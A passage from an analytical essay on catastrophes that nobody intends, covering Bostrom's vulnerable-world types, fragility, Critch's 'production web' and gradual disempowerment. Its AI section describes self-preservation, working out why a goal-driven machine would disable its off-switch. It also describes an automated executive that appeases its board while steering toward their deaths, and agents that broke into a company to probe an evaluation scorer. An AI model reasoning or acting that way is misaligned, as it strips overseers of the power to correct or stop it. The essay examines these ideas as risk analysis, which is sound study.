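3. People's motives vary. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

By "devastation" Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of 8 billion people is 1.2 billion, which as a share of humanity is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu together. The 6.8 billion survivors might well recover, so his threshold is far lower than an existential catastrophe. He chose it because he was asking what would justify drastic measures such as intense surveillance, and a disaster short of extinction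 might justify them. He mentions a stronger hypothesis about existential catastrophe but doesn't examine it. He considers even the weaker one an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes four types of vulnerability, which need very different motives.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who acts | Motive needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes": a nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Individuals and small groups | Willingness to cause mass destruction, whether from hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity |
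| 2a | "Safe first strike": whichever side attacks first survives | A few powerful states | Ordinary self-interest, above all the fear of an attack |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | A great many people, none of whom matters much alone | Money, status or convenience |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter | Normally responsible people | Any ordinary reason for using a new technology |

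Only type 1 depends on people who want to destroy things, and even they may not want civilisation to fall. One person with easy nukes could hardly bomb hundreds of cities without getting caught. Civilisation falls because hundreds of people, acting separately, each destroy at least one city. An extortionist in one city and a man with a grudge in another may both want the rest of the world to carry on. A catastrophe can therefore consist entirely of malicious acts and still be impersonal, because no agent intends the whole catastrophe. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, however, one group could both intend the catastrophe and cause it.

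In type 2a, the actors are few and frightened. During the Cold War, both superpowers kept missiles on submarines so that they could retaliate after an attack, and this made it less tempting to attack first. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Each side would then have feared a sudden attack and known that the other feared one too. The same technology would be much less alarming between Finland and Sweden. (He suggests in a note that a race to build superintelligent machines could be a real case of type 2a.)

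The 100-state game is closest to type 2b. Bostrom points out that driving would not be a problem for the climate if only a small fraction of the people who could drive did. A motive shared by billions of people has to be ordinary, like wanting to get to work. The more contributors a catastrophe needs, the less it can depend on malice, because malicious people are rare.

Type 0 differs in that it involves no conflict between individual and common interests. The people responsible would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they would be wrong about the danger. Bostrom's precedent is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, because they assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the other one, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned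 islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The differences in motive matter most for choosing remedies. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from type 1 by only 5 or 10 per cent, because very few people need to use a sufficiently destructive technology to cause a catastrophe. Reducing type 1 risk therefore requires extremely effective policing. Policing would do little about type 2a, in which the governments that control the police are the danger, so Bostrom proposes global governance instead.

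### Evolution without a planner

A permanent loss can occur without destructive technology. Bostrom's 2002 catalogue of existential risks ends with the "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably loses what people value. The whimper that concerns him most results from competition. He outlined the argument in an appendix and published a longer version in 2004.

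Human evolution is slow because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years. Digital minds, whether machine intelligences or copies of human minds, could reproduce almost instantly, so natural selection among them could be very fast. Some of these minds would spend part of their wealth on unprofitable activities, which Bostrom calls hobbies, while others would put all of it into growth.

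Suppose the two groups start with equal wealth, which grows at 9 per cent a year for the hobbyists and 10 per cent for the others. After a century, the hobbyists own about 29 per cent of the total, and after five centuries about 1 per cent. They are richer than ever in absolute terms, as long as something protects their property. If nothing does, their more efficient competitors can take what they have, and the hobbyists die out. Music could disappear this way even if nobody disliked it. Consciousness might also disappear if minds without it needed fewer resources to run.

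A society could tax the others to support its hobbyists, but it would fall behind societies that didn't. Bostrom concludes that the only protection may be a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. He also warns that the crucial choices might come early. For example, a race to colonise space could favour settlers who used all their resources to send out more settlers, and the race might be impossible to stop once it had begun.

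Bostrom presents this as a suggestive story, not a proof. Its weakest step is assuming that what people value will be a handicap. Humans presumably play because play was useful to their ancestors, and curiosity or friendship might be just as useful to digital minds. But that would be luck, and Bostrom's point is that nothing guarantees it. The argument requires only that competition continues and rewards something other than what people care about.

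### Dystopias that nobody chose

Ord, in *The Precipice*, says that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". One such future is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He divides these dystopias according to how many of the people living in them want them. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, explains the division with examples of its own:

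- **Undesired dystopias**, which nobody wants. Everyone consumes resources without restraint because it pays each of them to do so, and all of them end up poorer.
- **Enforced dystopias**, which only some people want. The world of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the best-known example.
- **Desired dystopias**, which most people want. People gradually hand over their work to digital minds, which turn out not to be conscious, until a busy and sophisticated economy has nobody in it who can enjoy anything.

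The division depends on who wants the dystopia once it exists, not on who brought it about. A desired dystopia could therefore be an impersonal catastrophe. The people who handed their work to machines would have wanted each step, and the machines might insist that life was good, but nobody would have set out to create a world without experience. Even an enforced dystopia need not involve malice, since its rulers may sincerely believe they have built a good society.

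The undesired kind is the strangest of the three, because one would expect people to abolish a system they all hated. The writer Scott Alexander, who calls such processes Moloch, invented an extreme example, a society in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. A person who refuses to take part in a killing has broken the second rule and becomes the next victim, so everyone obeys.

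In the 100-state game, a state gains by using the technology whatever the others do, but people in Alexander's society obey only because they expect others to enforce the rules. If enough of them stopped on the same day, nobody would have a reason to start again. To do this, they need only a way to signal to one another. Such a dystopia would be permanent, and therefore existential, only if they could never send that signal, which is hard to imagine unless someone wanted to stop them. The 100-state trap is more durable because it would persist even if the states discussed it openly.

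### Fragility

In Bostrom's four types of vulnerability, a particular technology does the damage or makes it possible. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim proposes a fifth type, in which every technology is either beneficial or a mixed blessing (a white or grey ball in Bostrom's urn) and civilisation collapses because of their accumulation. New technologies depend on older ones, and a failure in one system can spread to the rest. Manheim hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, this fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

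Take a system that needs all its parts to work. If part *i* fails with probability F*ᵢ*, and the failures are independent, the probability that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F*ₙ*)

The arithmetic is the same as in Kemp and colleagues' five-layer example. A system of 100 parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, has about a 63 per cent chance of failing that year. Manheim contrasts a traditional farm, which needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, with a modern one, which needs satellites, microchips and remote servers. If the servers failed, a dairy farmer might no longer know how much feed to order. A traditional farmer could borrow a neighbour's horse, but a server failure would probably affect the neighbours too.

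Backups help a great deal when failures are independent. With two interchangeable suppliers for each of the 100 parts, the chance that the system fails drops from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. But the suppliers may share a weakness that nobody has noticed. Car manufacturers bought metallic paint from several companies to protect themselves, but all those companies got their pigment from the same factory in Japan. The manufacturers discovered this when the 2011 tsunami shut the factory down.

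The motives here are even more ordinary than in Bostrom's type 2b. A firm pays for reliability only as long as the firm itself benefits. At worst it goes bankrupt, and it doesn't count the damage its failure does to everyone else. All firms therefore spend less on resilience than would be best for society. Moderate spending may even make things worse, because rarer failures give people time to build larger and more closely connected systems before the next one. Manheim notes that neither better policing nor a change in people's goals would reduce this risk, since nobody is trying to do anything wrong.

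Manheim lists several assumptions behind the hypothesis. At least one critical system must keep losing resilience as it becomes more efficient. People must not become so rich that they can easily afford to make everything robust. Weaknesses must remain hard to find. For a collapse, the systems must also be impossible to replace with simpler ones, and their failures must spread or share a cause. Computer networks are an encouraging counterexample because engineers designed them to survive the failure of individual machines, but those were faults the engineers expected.

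Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical. "Almost certain" is a weaker claim than it sounds when time is unlimited, because even a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 a year makes a collapse more likely than not within 700 years. The more interesting claim is that fragility keeps rising, and the evidence for it is mostly examples. A collapse also doesn't have to be permanent, though Manheim gives one reason to fear that it might last. People discard old equipment and forget old skills as they go, so they can't simply return to the last version that worked.

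### Why don't they agree to stop?

An obvious objection to all these stories is that the actors can foresee the outcome. If all 100 states prefer zero to −90, they should sign a treaty.

Governments sometimes cooperate to prevent such outcomes. Under the Montreal Protocol, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and treaties are part of the reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. But people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway. Both sides accepted that the danger was real, yet together they built up 70,000 warheads. Bostrom calculates that the world spent well over 10 trillion dollars on nuclear weapons. Governments might have cooperated if the danger had been even greater, but he considers that "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization".

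The original game, without the threshold, shows why a treaty can be hard to keep. A signatory gives up 10 and avoids 1 unit of damage for every signatory, itself included, so a treaty benefits its members once it has more than ten. But if all 100 states have signed, any one of them can leave, gain 9 and still benefit from the others' restraint. If the others keep to the treaty anyway, more will leave, until only 11 remain and one more departure would make the treaty worthless to the rest. Each of those 11 states ends up at −89, compared with −90 if there were no treaty.

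A penalty of more than 9 for leaving would keep everyone in. So would a cheap substitute for the technology, if it cut the gain from using it to less than 1. Coordination is therefore possible, but only if something changes the payoffs in time. Bostrom observes that negotiations can take decades, while the time between noticing a danger and having to act on it may be short. Success also depends on how many violations the world can tolerate. A few smugglers of ozone-destroying chemicals would not undo the Montreal Protocol, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal.

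An authority strong enough to enforce such agreements would bring its own danger. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government could adopt a bad ideology, with no rival state left to show people a better way. The result would be an enforced dystopia, which somebody wants, so protecting against catastrophes that nobody wants could make this other kind more likely.

Even if coordination could always prevent these catastrophes, the objection would not show that they need an agent who aims at them.

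### Choice and technological determinism

Someone might object that phrases like "unchecked technological change" assume technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path of its own and people can only adapt to it. They might argue that engineers, investors and governments decide what to build, so if the result is a catastrophe, people chose it.

But everything that happens in the 100-state game results from the states' choices. The technology does nothing until a state decides to use it, and every state is free to abstain. We can predict that they won't abstain without supposing that anything forces them, just as we can predict that most people will pick up a banknote they find in the street. No state can choose between zero and −90 for everyone, because each chooses only for itself.

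Bostrom's hypothesis is likewise conditional. Devastation follows if development continues and the world does not change how it polices and governs itself. He came closer to determinism in 2002, when he wrote that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop. But his reason was political, that today's world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so the claim could become false if politics changed.

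Bostrom also argues that choices would matter even if every possible technology were bound to arrive eventually, because people could still influence the order. It would be much better to have a vaccine before an engineered virus than after it. He calls this approach "differential technological development" and suggests, for example, that scientists should not work on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bombs easier to produce. Even if someone else would eventually do the work, he argues, a scientist who does it must make at least some difference to the timing, since otherwise the research would be a waste of effort, and even a month's delay could be valuable.

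The objection does count against the image of the urn, in which a single hand draws balls whose colours nobody can predict. Bostrom admits this and adds that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that a crowd of prospectors might be reaching in for "gold and glory". Manheim prefers to compare civilisation to a robot exploring dangerous terrain, which can at least choose its direction. On either picture, "unchecked" is best taken to mean that nobody who could check the change has enough reason to do so, which means an unchecked change need not be unstoppable.

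### If everyone can foresee it

If someone explains the game to all 100 governments and they carry on regardless, they can no longer say the result surprised them. So it seems odd to keep calling the harm a side effect.

The governments would now satisfy the knowledge clause, and one could fairly call them reckless. But like the commuter who knows the climate science, they are not aiming at the harm. If the damage did not occur, they would all be glad, and each would still keep its 10.

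Bostrom's treatment of the first atomic bomb test clarifies the effect of foresight. If the explosion could have ignited the atmosphere and the scientists had overlooked this, as they later overlooked the lithium in Castle Bravo, the result would have been an accident, close to type 0. If they had instead calculated a 1 per cent chance of ignition and known that they needed ten more years to settle the question, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom classes this version as type 2a because the scientists go ahead on account of the rivalry. Knowing the odds makes them more responsible for the result, but their aim is still to beat Hitler to the bomb.

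The hardest cases are those in which someone wants the risk itself. In 2002, Bostrom noted that a state can gain an advantage by deliberately making its weapons or control systems less safe, so that its rival fears a war that neither side could stop. The strategy depends on this danger, but the state does not want the war. It hopes that its rival will back down, and the strategy has failed if war comes.

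## Artificial intelligence with and without a hostile agent

A state that frightens a rival by making its own weapons less safe still decides when to make the threat, but with artificial intelligence (AI), the weapon might make decisions too. A murderer could use an AI system to kill people, or a system could kill people while pursuing some goal of its own. People could also lose control of their economies and governments to machines without any person or machine trying to take it. Researchers disagree about how likely each of these outcomes is, and about whether the last could happen without a machine working against its owners.

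### A person who uses AI to destroy

Few people want to kill everyone, and so far they would also have needed rare skills to do it. The 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the sender had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, dry and store purified spores. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the case to explain the fear that AI could enable people with less training to carry out similar attacks.

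Suppose one person in 100 million would kill everyone if they could, and 10,000 people have the skill to do it. If the skill and the wish are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.0001. If AI systems gave 100 million people the skill, the expected number would rise to 1 without anyone becoming more malicious.

How much AI adds is harder to say. Chin cites one review that found little support for the idea that publicly available language models significantly increase the risk, and another study that found recent models could give a motivated attacker significant guidance. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, mentions a company that investigated whether machine learning could help create toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. Someone who designed such a compound would still have to make and release it, and even a poison that killed a whole city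 would fall far short of killing everyone.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe an AI-assisted attacker's capability as a function of what the attacker could do alone, what the AI can do, and what outside resources, such as a laboratory, the attacker can reach. They don't assume that assistance always helps. Showing that it helps requires comparing people who have the AI with similar people who don't.

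In such an attack the AI may do exactly what its user asks. It could be an agent by Torres's definition if it chooses its own actions, but the malice is the user's. Making AI systems more obedient would therefore not protect against this danger, and could make them more useful to attackers.

### An AI with other goals

The best-known argument for existential risk from AI does not assume that the AI is hostile to humans. It relies on two ideas that Bostrom set out in 2012. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals lead to some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these are useful for achieving almost any goal.

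Kasirzadeh recalls an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which people ask a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the subject, made the same point in 2008, remarking that such an AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

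One can set out the argument like this:

1. An AI becomes able to plan and act on a large scale, and people can't reliably stop it.
2. Its goal gives too little weight to human lives.
3. Having more resources and less interference would help it to achieve that goal.
4. People use many of the resources and might interfere.

The AI then has a reason to take the resources and to prevent people from interfering, whatever its goal is.

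Suppose Minsky's machine cares only about whether somebody proves the hypothesis. If it keeps running, the chance of a proof is 90 per cent. If its operators switch it off, the chance is 20 per cent, because human mathematicians might still find one. The machine could try to disable the switch, with a 70 per cent chance of success. If it tries, the chance of a proof is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

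compared with 0.2 if it lets the operators switch it off. Even a 1 per cent chance of disabling the switch would make the attempt worthwhile, since failing leaves the machine no worse off than complying. The operators' lives don't appear anywhere in the calculation.

The answer changes if the operators have a second, equally good machine. The chance of a proof is then 90 per cent whatever the first machine does, so the first machine has no reason to resist shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki stress conditions like these. Acquiring resources may also hinder a machine's objective more than it helps, and an objective could reward a machine for accepting an authorised shutdown.

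The example also assumes that the machine has a stable goal and acts on calculations about how to achieve it. Developers often train systems by rewarding good answers, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this doesn't show that a system will try to maximise the reward after training. In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved that the best strategies in certain idealised environments tend to keep options open, but a trained system may not follow the best strategy. Even a system that has a reason to resist shutdown may not recognise that reason or be able to act on it.

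The argument is therefore better at explaining how an AI could destroy people without hating them than at predicting that one will. AI has already caused harm without evident malice on a much smaller scale. In August 2026, the testing organisation METR reported that AI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked.

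For anyone trying to stop it, an indifferent machine with these abilities would be much more like an enemy than an asteroid, because it could anticipate their defences and look for ways round them. Its indifference would still matter somewhat. Unlike a malicious machine, one that only needed electricity might leave people alone if it could get enough elsewhere.

### Does AI need a wish to dominate?

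Some scientists think the worry about hostile AI rests on confusing intelligence with the desire for power. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that humans want to dominate one another because their ancestors evolved in competition for survival. They said AI systems did not evolve this way and so have no survival instinct or urge to dominate unless people give them one. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar argument.

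This is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to seek power merely because it is clever, but a weaker one to the argument from instrumental convergence, in which the machine seeks power in order to do something else. Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct.

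Zador and LeCun's argument could still count against the second premise. If engineers choose machines' goals, they might manage to choose modest ones that include respect for human instructions. But the absence of a survival instinct doesn't show whether engineers can do this reliably, which is a technical question.

The argument does not apply to the murderer, because the wish to kill comes from the human user. It also does not help with catastrophes in which nobody wants to dominate anyone, such as those caused by ordinary commercial competition.

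### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) contains several stories in which AI leads to human extinction and no single person or machine is the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times, or if one friend stops to look in a shop window and has to catch up with the others.

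In his main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and software companies use it to build assistants for managers. It turns out the assistants can manage staff directly. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry adopt the software. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

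Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become extremely cheap, which makes it hard to bring a competition case against the firms, because such cases depend mainly on showing harm to consumers. Even the firms' board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the firms for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't.

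Critch then changes the details, but humanity dies out in every version. In one, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and countries with strict regulations loosen them or lose their economic importance.

The same thing happens each time because competition rewards fast production, whoever does it. Critch calls this pressure a control loop. A thermostat is a simple control loop because it returns a room to the same temperature whichever window is open. If a government in the story bans automated managers, the pressure remains, and firms automate something else or move to another country.

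He doesn't treat these processes as agents, because he thinks that would confuse more than it would help. People can explain the extinction by listing what each firm did, or by describing the competition that led all of them to do it. He compares these explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different ways. He recommends giving every AI system a strong preference for keeping humans alive and in charge, based on the first explanation, and reducing the pressure to produce, based on the second.

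In another of Critch's stories, two countries build systems that detect attacks and automatically retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, human officers watch the screens under public orders to retaliate, and the same malfunction has the same result. Putting people in charge of retaliation doesn't help because both countries still rely on threats of annihilation to deter each other. The researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe call dangers that come from such relationships "structural risks". The war is also an accident, and a more reliable detector would make it less likely.

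The production web is an illustrative scenario, which assumes that companies slow to automate will lose out to competitors in almost every industry. One reader objected that large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against firms that automate too much. A state-owned water company with no competitors, for example, could keep its human managers for decades. The argument is most plausible in industries where customers can switch quickly to a cheaper supplier, and least plausible where governments or monopolies control how fast automation happens.

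### Would loyal machines prevent it?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the story depended on a more familiar problem, misalignment. An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its user wants. Christiano accepted that an aligned firm would automate and produce as much as it could, but he argued that it would let its shareholders decide how to use the proceeds. If oxygen were running out, its machines would work as hard to secure oxygen as to secure electricity. An aligned automated chief executive would also warn the board of the coming catastrophe and try to arrange a way to avoid it. If it did neither, it was misaligned, and the way to prevent the catastrophe was to solve that problem.

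Critch replied that the chief executive could have its board's approval at every step. At first it would consult the board regularly, but this would slow the company down. The board would then tell it to consult them less often, even after it warned that its decisions would match their wishes less closely. Every board would want the others to stop reducing consultation, but they would fail to reach an agreement, and competition law might even forbid one.

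Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is dangerous to treat an almost perfectly aligned system as if it were perfect. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The comparison applies only if errors accumulate, and a board that corrected them every month would keep them from building up.

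Christiano replied that this chief executive was plainly misaligned. He considered it a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent: a machine that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while understanding that its actions will lead to their deaths.

They also disagreed about how much it costs to care about people. Christiano imagined an owner who saves 95 per cent of their income and spends the rest on human welfare, while the average owner saves 99 per cent. He estimated that this owner's share of world wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the fall is nearer a third.) Bostrom's hobbyists lost much more, but only over five centuries in which the economy grew by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Christiano thought the cost of keeping people safe was far too small to drive out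 the owners who paid it on any timescale that mattered.

Critch agreed that the long-run loss was tiny, but he worried about the early years of the transition, when a small advantage might decide who set the rules. Suppose a business culture focused only on growth develops inside one country and makes it slightly more productive. A rival country copies it to keep up. Each change is too small to alarm the regulators, and by the time leaders want to reverse the process, they no longer have the power. He added that growth-minded organisations in different countries might cooperate easily because they share one simple goal. Christiano doubted this, because a firm that shared its methods freely with foreign competitors would lose business to firms that charged for them.

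Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that a few governments could stop the process. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the world economy. Honest AI advisers would warn these governments that the current course would kill everyone, including the leaders, and governments have gone to war for much weaker reasons. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment with individual users would remove most of the risk, though he allowed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks anyway. He expected the harder coordination problems to come earlier, while humans were still developing the technology.

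In 2021, Critch estimated a chance of at least 10 per cent that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would cause extinction this century, and a chance of no more than about 3 per cent that a single AI would take over. These were personal judgements, and nobody in the discussion could show they were wrong.

Part of the dispute is about the word "aligned". Christiano is right that the machines in the story are badly misaligned if the word includes helping users escape a trap they all dislike. If it means only doing what each user asks, loyal machines could make things worse, because in the game with a hundred states a perfectly loyal adviser would tell its own state to use the technology. The same adviser could also explain why a treaty would be better and help check that others were keeping it. A lot therefore depends on whether people hand over important decisions before their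 machines become good at helping them reach agreements.

### Sudden and accumulating disasters

The production web involves a single pressure throughout. Kasirzadeh instead considers how several unrelated harms from AI could combine, and contrasts two hypotheses. According to the decisive hypothesis, the existential risk from superintelligent AI is the risk of "abrupt large-scale events" that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. According to the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

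Suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than 100, and AI-related disruptions reduce this limit by 3 every year. After 20 years the limit is 40, so a shock of 50 that the society would have absorbed in the first year now causes it to collapse. Most of the explanation for the collapse lies in the disruptions that lowered the limit, not in the final shock.

Kasirzadeh's main scenario takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made it hard to know what is true, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to cooperate. Governments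 can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The people who launch the cyberattack and produce the propaganda in this scenario intend harm, but none of them has to want civilisation to end. The attackers could be after a ransom. A severe solar storm that damaged the same power grids might have had the same result. Like the man-made disasters in Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, the collapse can be impersonal even though several of its causes are hostile acts.

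Kasirzadeh counts Ord among those who accept the decisive view, because in *The Precipice* Ord describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. The decisive and accumulative hypotheses are closer than this suggests, because Ord dates slow catastrophes to their point of no return, and the accumulative hypothesis also ends with a datable trigger. They differ mainly over what happens before that date. On the decisive hypothesis, one system spreads its influence through a society that might otherwise have been healthy. On the accumulative hypothesis, many separate systems have each damaged a part of society, and the damage in one part makes the others worse.

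An obvious objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but most governments and supply chains survived it, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. The scenario itself doesn't explain why survivors of the blackout and the wars could never rebuild. Liu and colleagues don't explain why recovery would be impossible after their "boring apocalypses" either.

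A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that society is that complicated, and that a model that ignored this would be less realistic. That is a fair reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. Kasirzadeh recommends testing the hypothesis with computer simulations. Until researchers run them, the hypothesis remains a plausible outline.

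The two hypotheses call for different precautions. International inspectors could monitor a few very advanced AI projects, much as they monitor nuclear material. A build-up of smaller harms would require regulators in many sectors to share information, because a bank supervisor, for example, would not normally know that voters had stopped believing the news.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose control of their future through a series of small improvements in AI, with no sudden takeover or other triggering event. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, spend money and make choices. They also depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to look after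 the people who used to do it.

A government funded by taxes on 20 million workers, for example, has a strong interest in keeping them healthy and reasonably content. That interest weakens if the taxes come from automated factories instead. If the government also has automated police, it has less to fear from a general strike or a mutiny. These changes can reinforce one another, because firms that no longer need workers can spend their profits on influencing politicians, who can then weaken the laws that protect everyone else.

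The argument assumes that AI will become cheaper and better than people at nearly everything, including governing and making culture, and that organisations that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't. It also assumes that institutions treat people well in large part because they need them, and that people won't be able to regain their influence once they have lost it.

History partly supports the assumption that societies neglect people they don't need, since rulers who could live on oil revenue have often paid little attention to their subjects. But many societies support pensioners and severely disabled people who produce nothing that can be sold. They may do so only because workers expect to grow old themselves and have relatives who need care, in which case the support might disappear once nobody was a worker. It could also survive for moral reasons, or because voters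 had made it law while they still had the power to.

Chin sketches a similar path, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Chin cites as a precedent the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when one large sell order and the reactions of automated traders erased almost a trillion dollars from the American stock market. The crash shows that a system that people spent years automating can behave in ways nobody intended. However, prices recovered in less than half an hour, so the crash offers little support for the claim that people would lose control permanently.

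Losing their jobs would not be enough to starve people, because somebody would own the automated firms and governments could tax them. Christiano made this point in reply to Critch, noting that taxes already transfer far more from high savers to low savers than competition slowly takes away. His reply is strongest if taxpayers and voters keep their power throughout the transition, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

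Sienicki and Sienicki criticize arguments from delegation more generally. People often hand over decisions without losing control of them. A passenger who lets a pilot fly the plane, for example, can still choose another airline. On their account, delegation becomes an existential danger only if people permanently lose the practical means of changing the arrangement, and anyone who predicts this loss has to explain why it would happen. A low level of human influence in 2050 would not by itself show that the loss was permanent.

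They also say that someone has to decide which kinds of influence matter, and whose. Suppose 10,000 people owned all the machines and governed everyone else. Humanity would still control its future in one sense, though most people would have no say in it. The owners would be agents with their own interests, and a catastrophe that began without anyone intending it could continue because the owners wanted it to.

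### How taxonomies record intent

Researchers who classify AI risks have to decide how to treat intent. In 2018, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger sorted AI catastrophes partly by agency, with separate classes for human agency, AI agency, many interacting agents, and no agency. Chin treats intent as one of seven features of a risk. Another is whether the risk involves one agent or many.

| Risk | Intent, according to Chin | Agents involved |
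|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Intentional | One |
| Cyberattack | Intentional | One |
| Sudden loss of control to an AI | Variable | One |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Many |
| Environmental damage from AI's energy use | Unintentional | Variable |
| Geopolitical instability from an AI race | Unintentional | Variable |

Only two of the six risks require anyone to intend harm. Chin therefore prefers "risk modelling" to "threat modelling", which implies a threatening actor. A sudden loss of control requires an AI competent enough to carry out a catastrophic plan, but the AI need not intend the catastrophe.

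"Intentional" in the table is also broader than "malicious". Chin cites Stuxnet as a precedent for a cyberattack. This computer worm reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Whoever wrote it presumably wanted to delay Iran's nuclear programme, and would have had no reason to attack a building that played no part in it.

Researchers may class an AI catastrophe as intentional or unintentional depending on which part of it they look at, and a single column for intent cannot record both answers. Chin calls the danger of war from an AI race unintentional because the war is a side effect of the race. Critch and Tsimerman class the drone war they describe as intentional because they look at the killing itself.

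Taxonomies also differ in how they treat disempowerment that happens without any disaster. Chin defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of disruptions that ends when a critical event triggers a catastrophe, which is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. But Chin then describes people slowly losing their jobs and autonomy without any critical event. The category therefore covers both sudden collapse and gradual disempowerment without collapse.

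Sienicki and Sienicki keep these apart. They recognise three existential outcomes, which are extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, and they note that the last could happen while people were numerous and prosperous. They then divide the total risk according to whether a civilisation-scale disaster takes place:

Total risk = P(disaster) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome and no disaster)

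Here Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if the disaster happens. They give no estimates. If the chance of a disaster were 10 per cent and Q were 80 per cent, disasters would contribute 2 percentage points to the total. If there were also a 3 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment without a disaster, the total would be 5 per cent, and a researcher who studied only disasters would miss more than half of it.

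## Whether systems are agents, and who answers for the harm

The production web and the hundred-state game contain many agents, but none of them wants the final result. A defender of an agent clause could reply that the web itself, or the market, wants it. A clause requiring malice or knowledge could then cover catastrophes that no person intends, because the system would intend them. Whether this reply works depends on what something must be able to do to count as an agent.

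### Two tests of agency

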